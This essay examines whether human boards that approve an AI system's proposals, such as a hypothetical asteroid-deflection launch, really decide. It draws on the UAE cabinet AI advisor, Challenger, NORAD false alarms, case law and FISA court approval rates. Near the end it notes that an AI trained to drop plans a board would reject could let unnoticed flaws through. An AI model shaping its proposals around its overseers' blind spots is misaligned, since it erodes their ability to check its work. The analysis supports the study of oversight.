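The United Arab Emirates is trying something like a shared AI briefing at the top of its government. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes that membership as already in effect.

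The cabinet approved a more detailed arrangement, the Cabinet AI Advisor, on 2 September 2026. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each subject before the cabinet and recommend what to do, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the Advisor will also link new topics to relevant past decisions. It is unclear whether the Advisor is the same system that took the advisory seat.

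Two weeks later, the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, held its first meeting with an AI system that analysed proposals, wrote executive summaries and supplied information during the discussion. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that members can trace the system's outputs to the original documents. That should help a member check a sentence she doubts in a summary, but it won't help her much with a document the summary left out unless she already knows the document exists.

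A system like this could reduce the hidden-profile problem. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), one expert gives the example of a transport policy that affects the economy and the environment. A transport minister might not know what the environment ministry knows, but could learn it from software that processes both ministries' papers. However, the software can pass on only what somebody has written down, and the cabinet's advisers work from an approved set of inputs and sources. If ministers stop bringing their own information because the briefing looks complete, the cabinet could end up knowing less.

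The experts in WAM's report said that the Advisor would support ministers without replacing their judgement. Those experts take part in a state programme, so they aren't independent, and nobody has published figures on how often ministers depart from the Advisor's recommendations. Jury theorems may also apply poorly to these bodies. The National describes the Abu Dhabi council's chairman, Sheikh Khaled, as personally approving several of the meeting's main decisions, and when one person decides, the number of members matters less than whether any of them will contradict him.

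A briefing that every minister reads would give an AI system more influence than one vote among many, though the advisory seat attracts attention because it looks like a machine joining the cabinet. The Advisor will also follow up decisions and their implementation around the clock, and the cabinet has approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions. Ministers may therefore learn from the Advisor whether its own recommendations worked.

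### The Challenger teleconference

A board can fail to refuse even when it has good information and a strict voting rule. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took detailed testimony about the night before the launch.

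The forecast for the launch was well below freezing. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had leaked past one of the seals on that flight. At about 8:45 p.m., engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, joined a conference call with NASA and recommended against launching below 53°F.

NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. This amounted to a single-veto rule, under which Thiokol's objection was enough to block the launch.

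Thiokol then asked to leave the call for five minutes but stayed off for about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present then reversed the recommendation. When Thiokol returned to the call and announced this, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

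Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Contractors normally had to convince NASA that they were ready to fly, but that evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly described the same reversal, which mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and when NASA asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five didn't, even on the fatal flight.

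Whoever sets the burden of proof decides the unclear cases. Suppose the evidence shows that 30 of 100 proposed launches are safe and 10 are unsafe, but leaves the other 60 in doubt. A board will approve 90 launches if it requires proof of danger to stop one, but only 30 if it requires proof of safety to approve one. An AI system that presents a mission as ready and invites objections has in effect chosen the first rule for its board.

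Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, who held the two highest levels of authority over the launch, didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that Mulloy had waived an O-ring launch restriction for six flights in a row. Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to warn him that rough seas might stop ships from recovering parts of the boosters, but he didn't mention the O-rings. He testified that the matter belonged at his own level and that his team had settled it. William Lucas, the director of NASA's Marshall centre, heard the next morning only that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the weather and that everyone now agreed.

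The Presidential Commission concluded that the decision-makers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The Commission already knew the outcome, and Moore and Aldrich might have found Mulloy as persuasive as Thiokol's managers did. But they would have had to make the decision themselves, and nobody at their level got to do that. The waivers had also made the danger look familiar. Mistry (2026) warns in *Assumption Management in Complex Spaceflight* that people can mistake one mission's survival for proof that the system is ready for more risk.

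NASA could refuse a launch. Just after noon on the day of the teleconference, its mission managers had called off that day's attempt because of high crosswinds. Anyone could read the wind speed off an instrument, but the launch criteria set no temperature limit for the joints, so the engineers had to argue for a new limit on the eve of a launch. Mulloy objected that a 53°F limit might keep NASA from launching until April. He was considering the whole winter's launches, although the immediate decision was whether to fly on one very cold morning.

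### False alarms at NORAD

A few years earlier, American officers had far less time to judge much worse news. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, sent its computers' assessments to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. On 9 November 1979, the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, later reported that somebody had accidentally fed test data into the live warning system.

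*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays an account by Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense. The display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found nothing, and satellites hadn't detected the launches either. According to Brown, officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds, and a conference of the command posts dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. In a more alarming summary by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown was writing partly to reassure the president, so his timings may make the system look better than it was. In both accounts, the warning was false and the United States launched no nuclear attack.

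Strategic Air Command's display gave another false warning at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, showing two missiles coming from submarines and then many more. A faulty chip at NORAD was replacing zeros with twos in the missile counts sent to other command posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, gives three reasons why the officers soon disbelieved their screens: the sensors had detected no missiles, the pattern of the attack made no sense, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

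The officers did take precautions. Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Nobody called the third level, a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president. When the same fault recurred on 6 June, officers stopped at the first level, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

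### What makes refusal possible

The officers at the command posts could check the computer's conclusion against independent evidence, because satellites and one of the radar systems sent them data that didn't pass through NORAD's computers. At Thiokol, both sides argued over the same charts. Boisjoly and a colleague had been trying since October to get better data on how the rubber behaved in the cold, and without it neither side had new evidence to present.

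The amount of time available mattered less than how it was used. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one could have arrived much sooner. NASA and Thiokol had about 13 hours between the start of the call and the scheduled launch, but did not use that time to get new measurements. The constructed board's 30 days are useful because telescopes can observe the asteroid every clear night, and would be much less useful if the board used them to reread the briefing.

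The officers were also freer to doubt their screens because of the reversion outcome, meaning what would happen if they were wrong. Crews could start the bombers' engines and shut them down an hour later, so disbelieving the warning didn't mean leaving the bombers parked under a possible attack. If it had, the officers would have been under enormous pressure to believe the warning. The constructed board could similarly have engineers fuel and test the rocket while an observatory checks the orbit, and still be able to launch or refuse by the 29th day.

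The NORAD cases are only partly reassuring, because the officers were used to false alarms. According to Hart and Goldwater, they held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, along with 3,703 routine ones, and no attack came. People who know that their equipment is often wrong will check it. The constructed board's members may see only one asteroid alarm in their lifetimes, from a system they have never seen make a mistake, so they may be less likely to check it.

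Experience with false alarms could also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* records that Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, had complained after the 1979 alarm of a "complacency" that disturbed him. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have recognised a real attack that began with stray data, which a false alarm cannot show.

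The two senators also recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from the people who decide how to respond. They admitted that this was mostly intuition, since hardly anyone had studied it formally. The AI system in the constructed case does both jobs, so an error in judging whether there is an attack goes straight into the choice of response.

### After the vote

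Once a board has approved a launch, other people and machines control when it happens and whether it stops. In the last nine minutes of a shuttle countdown, a computer on the ground ran the sequence and could halt it if a reading went out of range. With 31 seconds left, the shuttle's own computers took over. They started the main engines about six seconds before lift-off and could still shut them down, but nobody could turn off the solid boosters once they lit.

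Automatic holds like these are a real safeguard and work faster than any committee could, but they only catch problems that somebody has listed in advance. There was no limit on joint temperature the morning Challenger flew, so every reading could pass the computers' checks.

The facts can change between the vote and the launch. NASA completed its formal readiness review for Challenger on 15 January, 12 days before a forecast of cold weather alarmed Thiokol's engineers. The reviewers had not approved a launch at that temperature. To deal with late news, NASA put a management team in charge from 48 hours before launch until after landing, and the team asked everyone to call if a problem arose. The arrangement was sensible, but it failed because the people who knew about the problem decided not to call.

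The constructed board meets only once, so it can't reconsider its vote before launch. If it votes on day 5 and the rocket leaves on day 28, astronomers could gather 23 more nights of observations. The alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4 collapsed in five nights. Engineers may also change the plan, for example by removing an instrument to save weight or choosing a different date. Even if each change is reasonable, the board might have rejected the spacecraft that results. Unless the board has said which changes need a new vote, the engineers or the AI system will decide what counts as the same mission.

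Whether anyone can reverse a launch depends largely on the hardware. A bomber crew can turn back if ordered to, but a ballistic missile can't. Controllers of a deflection craft could steer it away from the asteroid until late in the flight, if it has enough fuel and they still have radio contact. A board could therefore approve the launch without approving the collision.

The power to recall a mission should make a board more willing to approve it. The board in the earlier example thinks a missed mission is 99 times as bad as a needless one, so it launches only when the chance that the mission is needed is above 1%. If it could later recall needless missions and so avoid three-quarters of the harm they do, without ever recalling a necessary one, the ratio would rise to 396 and the threshold would fall to about 0.25%. A board that counted on recall would then be right to approve a mission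 with a 0.5% chance of being needed. But if nobody is assigned to watch for new evidence, or the only warning would come from the system that recommended the launch, the recall may never happen, and the board will have approved a mission it should have refused.

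## When an approval counts as a decision

At the end of the constructed case, seven people have voted for a launch. Whether they have decided to launch depends on what a decision is. Philosophers and judges have defined "decision" differently, and an approval can count as a decision on one account but not on another.

### Three accounts and four boards

On the authorisation account, a decision is the act that makes something official, as a minister's signature brings a regulation into force regardless of what the minister was thinking. On the weighing account, people decide when they settle an open question by considering the reasons on each side. On the difference account, they decide when their choice changes what happens.

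Consider four versions of the constructed case. In each, the AI system sends the same sound plan and all seven members approve it.

- One board studies the file, orders new measurements and agrees with the plan.
- One board signs without opening the file.
- One board studies the file and agrees, but the government has secretly told the engineers to launch even if the board refuses.
- One board wrote the launch criteria five years ago: a probability of impact above 1% and a diameter above 50 metres. It now meets only to confirm that the asteroid meets both.

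| The board | Did it authorise the launch? | Did it weigh the reasons? | Did its choice make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the file and agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signs unread | Yes | No | Partly |
| Would have been bypassed | In form only | Yes | No |
| Confirms its own criteria | Yes | Yes, five years ago | Yes, mostly five years ago |

The difference account contains two tests: whether a different vote would have changed the outcome, and whether a worse plan would have changed the vote. A board that signs without reading passes only the first, because it could have stopped the launch by not signing but would have approved a worse plan too. A bypassed board passes only the second, because the launch would have gone ahead however it voted. A board needs to pass both to have much real authority.

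The bypassed board can still deserve credit or blame. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that someone who acts for his own reasons can be responsible for what he does, even if another person would have forced him to do it had he hesitated. The board members knew nothing of the secret order and voted as they thought best, so we can judge them for that vote. But anyone who wants to prevent another bad launch should take the matter up with the government.

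The board with the criteria made most of its decision before anyone had found the asteroid. That may give it more control than the board that studies the file, because no AI system had yet framed the question. But criteria written in advance can miss a risk. A push that is too weak moves the point of impact without preventing the impact, so a mission that meets both criteria could shift the impact from the open ocean towards a city. The members are still deciding when they confirm only if they may refuse for that reason. Otherwise they are just checking two numbers, which software could do.

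Engineers need the authorisation account during a countdown because they can check a signature but not what seven people were thinking. It is much less useful for working out how much of the decision the board made, because a signature satisfies it even if the signer never read the proposal.

### Deferring on the facts

Even a board that studies the file takes most of it on trust. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz explains what it means to accept someone's authority. In one of his examples, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons on both sides and gives a ruling. The two people could keep arguing about those reasons, but they have agreed to act on the ruling instead.

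On Raz's account, an authority's directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more reason to weigh. People are normally justified in accepting an authority if following its directives will help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding for themselves would.

He argues, in part, that the same reason shouldn't count twice. Suppose the board starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the asteroid will hit, and the observations multiply those odds by nine. The odds are now even, a probability of 50%. If the board then counts the AI system's recommendation as further evidence of the same strength, even though the system based it on the same observations, the board will arrive at 90%.

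People who accept an authority can still catch some of its mistakes. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong, though perhaps not by much. A far larger error might go unnoticed unless someone redid the sum. Similarly, even if the board couldn't calculate an orbit, it could reject a briefing that gives two dates for the same impact.

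Raz also separated authority over what to believe from authority over what to do. In the earlier example, the board with a 1% threshold accepts the system's 0.5% estimate and refuses the mission. It defers to the system only about what to believe. Similarly, a patient who takes her surgeon's word for everything that will happen with or without an operation still decides whether to have it.

The separation is harder to maintain if the board has no threshold of its own. It then has a probability but no view on how high a probability would justify a launch, so the only answer available is the one in the recommendation. Such a board has deferred on what to do, probably without meaning to. A board can also defer in this way by accepting a factual claim. If the system reports that no other plan is feasible within 30 days, and the board believes it, very little remains to decide. "Feasible" can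 hide a value judgement, like "needed" in the persuasion example.

A board might deliberately let the system decide what to do as well, on the grounds that the system has a better record. Raz's test may seem to support this, but he added that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Unlike a private person, a board also gets its power to approve from someone else, who may not have allowed it to delegate that power.

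### Whether the AI system decides

People readily say that a chess program decided to sacrifice its queen, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought they were right to. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. Dennett held that if this method predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in detail, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all it takes to have them.

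An engineer who had never seen the AI system's code could predict that it would recommend two spacecraft instead of one if new images showed that the asteroid was larger. So on Dennett's account, the system decides which plan to recommend. Critics object that the same method works on a thermostat, which can be described as "wanting" the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted the comparison and said that a thermostat and a person differ only in degree.

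On a rival view, only someone answerable can decide, meaning someone whom others can ask for reasons and can criticise, punish or dismiss if those reasons are bad. An AI system can give reasons when asked, but as far as anyone knows it has no career or reputation that matters to it.

Answerability seems more convincing as a condition for letting someone decide important things than as a definition of deciding. A dictator answers to nobody and can still decide to start a war. Defenders of the definition can reply that we condemn the dictator even when we can't remove him, while hardly anyone condemns a chess program. Young children are a harder case for them, because a four-year-old decides which biscuit to take long before anyone would hold her accountable for much.

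The constructed case doesn't depend on who is right. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) uses "decision" for an algorithm's output, but points out that an organisation decided to use AI for the task. A company's lawyer can decide to recommend a lawsuit, and the company can then decide whether to sue. Similarly, the AI system could decide what to recommend and the board could still decide whether to launch. If the board decided nothing, that is because of what it did or could not do, whether or not we call the software's output a decision.

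### The one who decides must hear

Judges have to settle whether an approval counts as a decision, because people's money and rights depend on it. A 1921 American law let the Secretary of Agriculture set the rates that agents charged at stockyards, but only after a "full hearing". In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* (1936), an examiner had taken the testimony, an Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument, and the Secretary had then signed the order. The agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument, and knew only what his staff had told him.

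The Court held that this, if true, was not a full hearing. "The one who decides must hear," it wrote. Subordinates could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, and the argument could be in writing, but the official who made the findings had to consider the evidence himself. In the order, he declared that he had given "careful consideration" to the entire record. The Court refused to treat that statement as conclusive, because officials could then satisfy the law by merely claiming to have considered the evidence. By the same reasoning, a statement in a board's minutes that it reviewed the file thoroughly would not be conclusive.

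The ruling has limits. Rate-setting under this law resembled a trial, and the Court contrasted it with ordinary executive action. A space launch is closer to executive action. The Court also didn't find that the Secretary had ignored the evidence. It sent the case back so that the agents could try to prove that he had. By the time the case returned, he had testified that he had read parts of the record and the agents' briefs. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court held the order void because the agents had not had a fair chance to answer the government's case, and it declined to examine how thoroughly he had read. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court said that nobody should have questioned him about his reasoning.

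So an American official who must hold a hearing has a duty to consider the evidence, but people who suspect that he didn't will find it very hard to prove. Judges have a good reason to limit inquiry into this, since every losing party would like to cross-examine the person who ruled against it. As a result, a court may be unable to tell whether an official considered a decision carefully or signed it without reading it.

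### A letter that nobody read

An Australian case tested what happens when a computer produces the words of a decision that no person has made. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request spoke to Pintarich, typed some information into a template for bulk letters and had the letter sent without reading it. The letter said the office would accept $839,115.43, a figure it described as including interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015.

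Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from a bank and paid on time. In 2016 the office told him that it would cancel only a very small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already decided in the letter to cancel nearly all of the interest. The first judge ruled against him because nothing in the letter or its background showed that the officer had deliberated on, assessed or analysed the request, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018).

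Pintarich also lost his appeal to the Federal Court of Australia, by two judges to one (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). The majority agreed with him that the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that there was no decision about the interest, because the officer had expressed a conclusion without first reaching it in his mind, and a decision of this kind required both.

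Justice Kerr dissented. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," he wrote, because technology has changed how people and agencies decide. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, receives back with an error and signs without checking. Nobody would let the official disown that letter by saying he had meant something else. Kerr thought that letting agencies disown computer-generated letters in this way would undermine administrative law.

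The majority said the circumstances were unusual and that their description of deciding might not apply to every issue. The case also doesn't settle what happens when software handles a matter from start to finish, because an officer was in charge of this one and did decide to give Pintarich time to pay. Some Australian laws expressly treat a computer program's decision as the agency's. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

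In both *Morgan* and *Pintarich*, judges required something like the weighing account, but the requirement helped opposite sides. In *Morgan*, stockyard agents tried to escape an official's order by showing that he had not thought about it. In *Pintarich*, the Australian agency relied on its own officer's lack of thought, and the taxpayer lost. A board that signed a launch approval without reading it could likewise claim that it had never decided anything, even if a contractor had relied on the signature and spent millions building a rocket. Kerr's approach seems better here because it holds careless approvers to what they signed.

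### When somebody else's number settles it

In the next two cases, a person or agency with formal power to decide relied on a private company's figures. The arrangements looked similar, but judges in Luxembourg and Washington described them very differently.

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, named in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose the factors behind it or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

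EU data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself a decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, argued that only the lender had made a decision. Accepting that argument would have left OQ, the loan applicant, with little protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. It would also have created a gap in the law that companies could use to avoid it.

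The CJEU's reasoning is close to the difference account. It focused on what usually determined the lender's answer rather than on the lender's formal power to approve. But it relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) stressed. It also didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as a decision. The rule covers automated processing of personal data that significantly affects an individual, so it wouldn't apply to data about an asteroid's orbit.

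The American case concerned the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural households, schools and libraries. Telecom carriers pay a share of certain revenues into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets that share every quarter (25.2% for the first quarter of 2022). According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a private non-profit company projects the fund's expenses, adds up the carriers' revenue estimates and submits the figures to the FCC for approval. An advocacy group challenged the arrangement, claiming among other things that the FCC had handed government power to the company.

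The Court rejected the challenge six to three because the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures before setting the share, according to the legal archive Oyez. Justice Elena Kagan concluded, in a passage quoted by SCOTUSblog, that the FCC "is in control" in every way that matters to the constitutional question.

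Under the FCC's rules, however, the projections count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days after publishing them, so they could be approved without anyone there reading them. The FCC may still read the figures, and adding up carriers' estimates takes far less judgement than predicting whether a stranger will repay a loan. But if an AI system's launch plan took effect after 14 days without a response from the board, few people would say the board was in control just because it could have objected.

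The two judgments are compatible because they answered different questions. The CJEU was deciding whether a woman could find out how a company had scored her, so it mattered what lenders did in practice. The Supreme Court was deciding whether the Constitution allowed the arrangement, and it gave most weight to the powers that the FCC had kept. The constitutional test is also easy to pass, as the Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power only twice, both times in 1935. An organisation that cites the FCC case to show that its board really decides would be relying on a weak test.

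### Advice treated as an order

English courts developed a rule between these two approaches, which other common-law countries share. A public official with the legal power to decide may take advice but must not act under dictation, that is, treat another person's view as binding.

The rule applies even when nobody has given an order. In 1970 the High Court reviewed a decision to refuse H. Lavender and Son permission to dig for gravel on farmland. The Minister of Housing had the power to grant permission, but his policy was to refuse it unless the Minister of Agriculture had no objection. The Minister of Agriculture objected, so the Minister of Housing refused. The court quashed the refusal because, in effect, the wrong minister had made the decision.

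The Minister of Housing could lawfully have asked for his colleague's opinion and given it great weight, but he was wrong to give his colleague a veto. A public board that adopted a policy of launching whenever an AI system recommended it would seem to be making a similar mistake, although a judge would first have to accept that a board can act under dictation from software, as it can from a minister.

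The rule is easy to enforce against an official who writes the policy down, as this minister did, but much harder against one who says each time that he gave the advice great weight and happened to agree.

A related rule applies to a board that only checks whether a launch meets its own criteria. Officials may adopt a policy in advance, but they mustn't refuse to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, also from 1970, a ministry had refused grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted the £25 limit as long as the ministry would listen to anyone with something new to say. A board could keep its criteria of 1% and 50 metres, but it would have to listen to an astronomer who warns that the mission might push the asteroid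 towards a city.

### Two hours to sell a company

Company law takes another approach. It treats a badly informed board's approval as a decision, but can hold the directors liable for it. In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, called a board meeting and announced that he had found a buyer for the company. The directors approved the sale after two hours. They relied only on his account of the details and merits of the deal, according to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*.

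American judges normally refuse to second-guess business decisions, even ones that turn out badly. But directors must first inform themselves of the important information reasonably available to them, as *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* explains. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held 3–2 that Trans Union's directors had failed to do this and were personally liable for gross negligence.

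The majority objected to how the directors had approved the deal. It may have been a good deal, since the price was well above the market price of Trans Union's shares. But the directors had no valuation of the company and had not read the merger agreement, so they couldn't have known whether the price was good. The constructed board is in much the same position if it votes at its only meeting, relying on a briefing from the system that proposed the launch.

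The effect on directors was weaker than the judgment suggests. In 1986 Delaware began letting companies exempt their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, and many did. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully selected experts. It is unclear whether an AI system's analysis would qualify unless a person takes responsibility for it. Directors would have a stronger claim to this protection if a chief engineer had actually reviewed the analysis and presented it as her own advice.

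### Who answers for a bad launch

Suppose the board approves the mission and the spacecraft pushes the asteroid onto a city that it would otherwise have missed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described one difficulty with assigning blame in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know and control how it would behave. If a machine keeps learning after it is put into use, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that in some cases nobody could fairly be blamed.

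The gap is probably narrower than this suggests. We can blame a man for keeping a tiger in his garden even though he can't predict what it will do. Designers who release a system they can't predict, and organisations that rely on it for dangerous work, have made a similar choice. The law can also require someone to pay for the damage without finding anyone at fault.

If there is an approving body, people will probably find someone to blame easily, and they may blame whoever signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

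One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had done most of the flying for years, so pilots had little practice at taking over when it suddenly stopped. Accounts that blamed only "pilot error" left this out.

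The constructed board could become a crumple zone, with its members blamed for approving an orbit that none of them could calculate. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. The board could do the same, and its members might then blame the AI system while its designers blame the seven people who signed the approval.

One reply to both excuses is that a body that accepts the power to approve also accepts a duty to inquire. The Supreme Court took this position in *Morgan*, where it called the duty to consider the evidence "inseparable from the exercise of the important authority conferred". Delaware's judges have recognized a similar duty that begins before any particular vote. Aronstam and Ross (2010) cite *Caremark*, in which a judge held that directors can stay reasonably informed only if they make sure the company has proper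 reporting systems. By analogy, the board should arrange access to an independent observatory before the first alert. If it never did, it can't excuse itself by saying the AI system was its only source.

The duty can cover only what the members could have done. They couldn't have recalculated the orbit, but they could have asked how often the system gives false alarms, ordered new measurements and set their own threshold for a launch. If they did all this and the mission still failed because of an error that no reasonable check would have found, they don't deserve the blame, though the system's designers might.

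The reply also works best for people who were free to turn the job down. A junior officer whose superiors order him to approve hundreds of targets a day hasn't accepted a power in the same sense. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that human approval of machine-generated targets can become "nominal input". If it does, the people who set the officer's workload are more responsible for the poor checking than he is. The board's members have more freedom. If they find they can't judge the proposals they receive, they can tell whoever appointed them, before the next alert, not to count their approval as a safeguard.

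## Measuring the board's share of the decision

Board members who doubt that they can judge the AI's proposals need a way to check, and so does whoever appointed them. A high approval rate proves very little about this, even though the obvious measure is how often the board refuses.

### Two boards that approve 97%

Suppose an AI system sends the same 1,000 proposals to two boards, and 30 of the proposals are bad. One board rejects exactly those 30, while the other rejects 30 at random and so catches only about one bad proposal, along with 29 good ones. Both boards approve 97%. An organisation that tried to increase vigilance by requiring its boards to reject at least 3% of proposals could end up with either kind of board.

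The approval rate also depends on what proposers choose to send. Suppose a proposer has 1,000 drafts, 200 of them weak, and could face either a strict board that catches 90% of weak proposals or a lax board that catches 10%. Neither board ever rejects a good proposal. With the strict board, the proposer files the 800 good drafts and only 10 weak ones, which it has mistaken for good. The board rejects nine of those 10, so it approves 801 of 810 proposals, or 98.9%. With the lax board, the proposer files everything and the board approves 980 of 1,000, or 98%. The strict board has the higher approval rate, although it approves only one weak proposal and the lax board approves 180.

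### The surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews government requests for intelligence surveillance. It works in secret and normally hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012, federal agencies made 33,900 requests and the judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. Critics often cite that figure as proof that the court is a rubber stamp.

Clarke argues in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that the figure is poor evidence. Government lawyers have dealt with the court so often that they can usually predict its answer. A request takes time and a failed one is embarrassing, so they have little reason to file one they expect to lose. In an ordinary lawsuit, the two sides can settle when the result is clear. A lawyer who wants a surveillance order has nobody to settle with, so she files the requests that will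 clearly succeed and drops the rest.

Judges approve nearly every request in other one-sided proceedings too. Clarke reports that they granted 99.93% of 50,419 requests for criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2022* lists only 55 denials in a year among 18,229 police requests to delay telling someone about a search. So the surveillance court's approval rate is not unusual, but that doesn't show that its judges are careful, because all of these judges might approve too readily.

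How often the court changes a request is better evidence. A judge usually gives a preliminary view of each request, and the government can revise it before filing the final version. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, reported that over three months in 2013 the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. In all of 2013, according to Lawfare, the court denied none of 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance and modified only 34, or about 2%. The two figures probably differ because the 2% covers only formal modifications by the court, while Walton also counted changes the government made after the court raised questions. If so, most of the court's influence doesn't appear in the final orders.

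Walton was defending his own court. His figure excludes typing errors but doesn't show how much the other changes mattered. A former chief judge of the court also said in March that its judges frequently make agencies modify their requests (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*).

Clarke's argument is weaker when proposals are easy to file. Police officers once had to put time and effort into each warrant request, which discouraged weak ones, but in much of the United States they can now apply from a phone, according to Tech Policy Press' *Electronic warrants undermine our rights*. An AI system can draft another launch plan with almost no effort, and embarrassment over a refusal doesn't deter it.

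The AI's designers could train it to drop any plan that the board would probably reject. This would raise the approval rate, but the board may reject good plans and approve bad ones. If the board never notices a certain kind of flaw, plans with that flaw would get through both the AI's filter and the board's review.

### Three minutes per warrant

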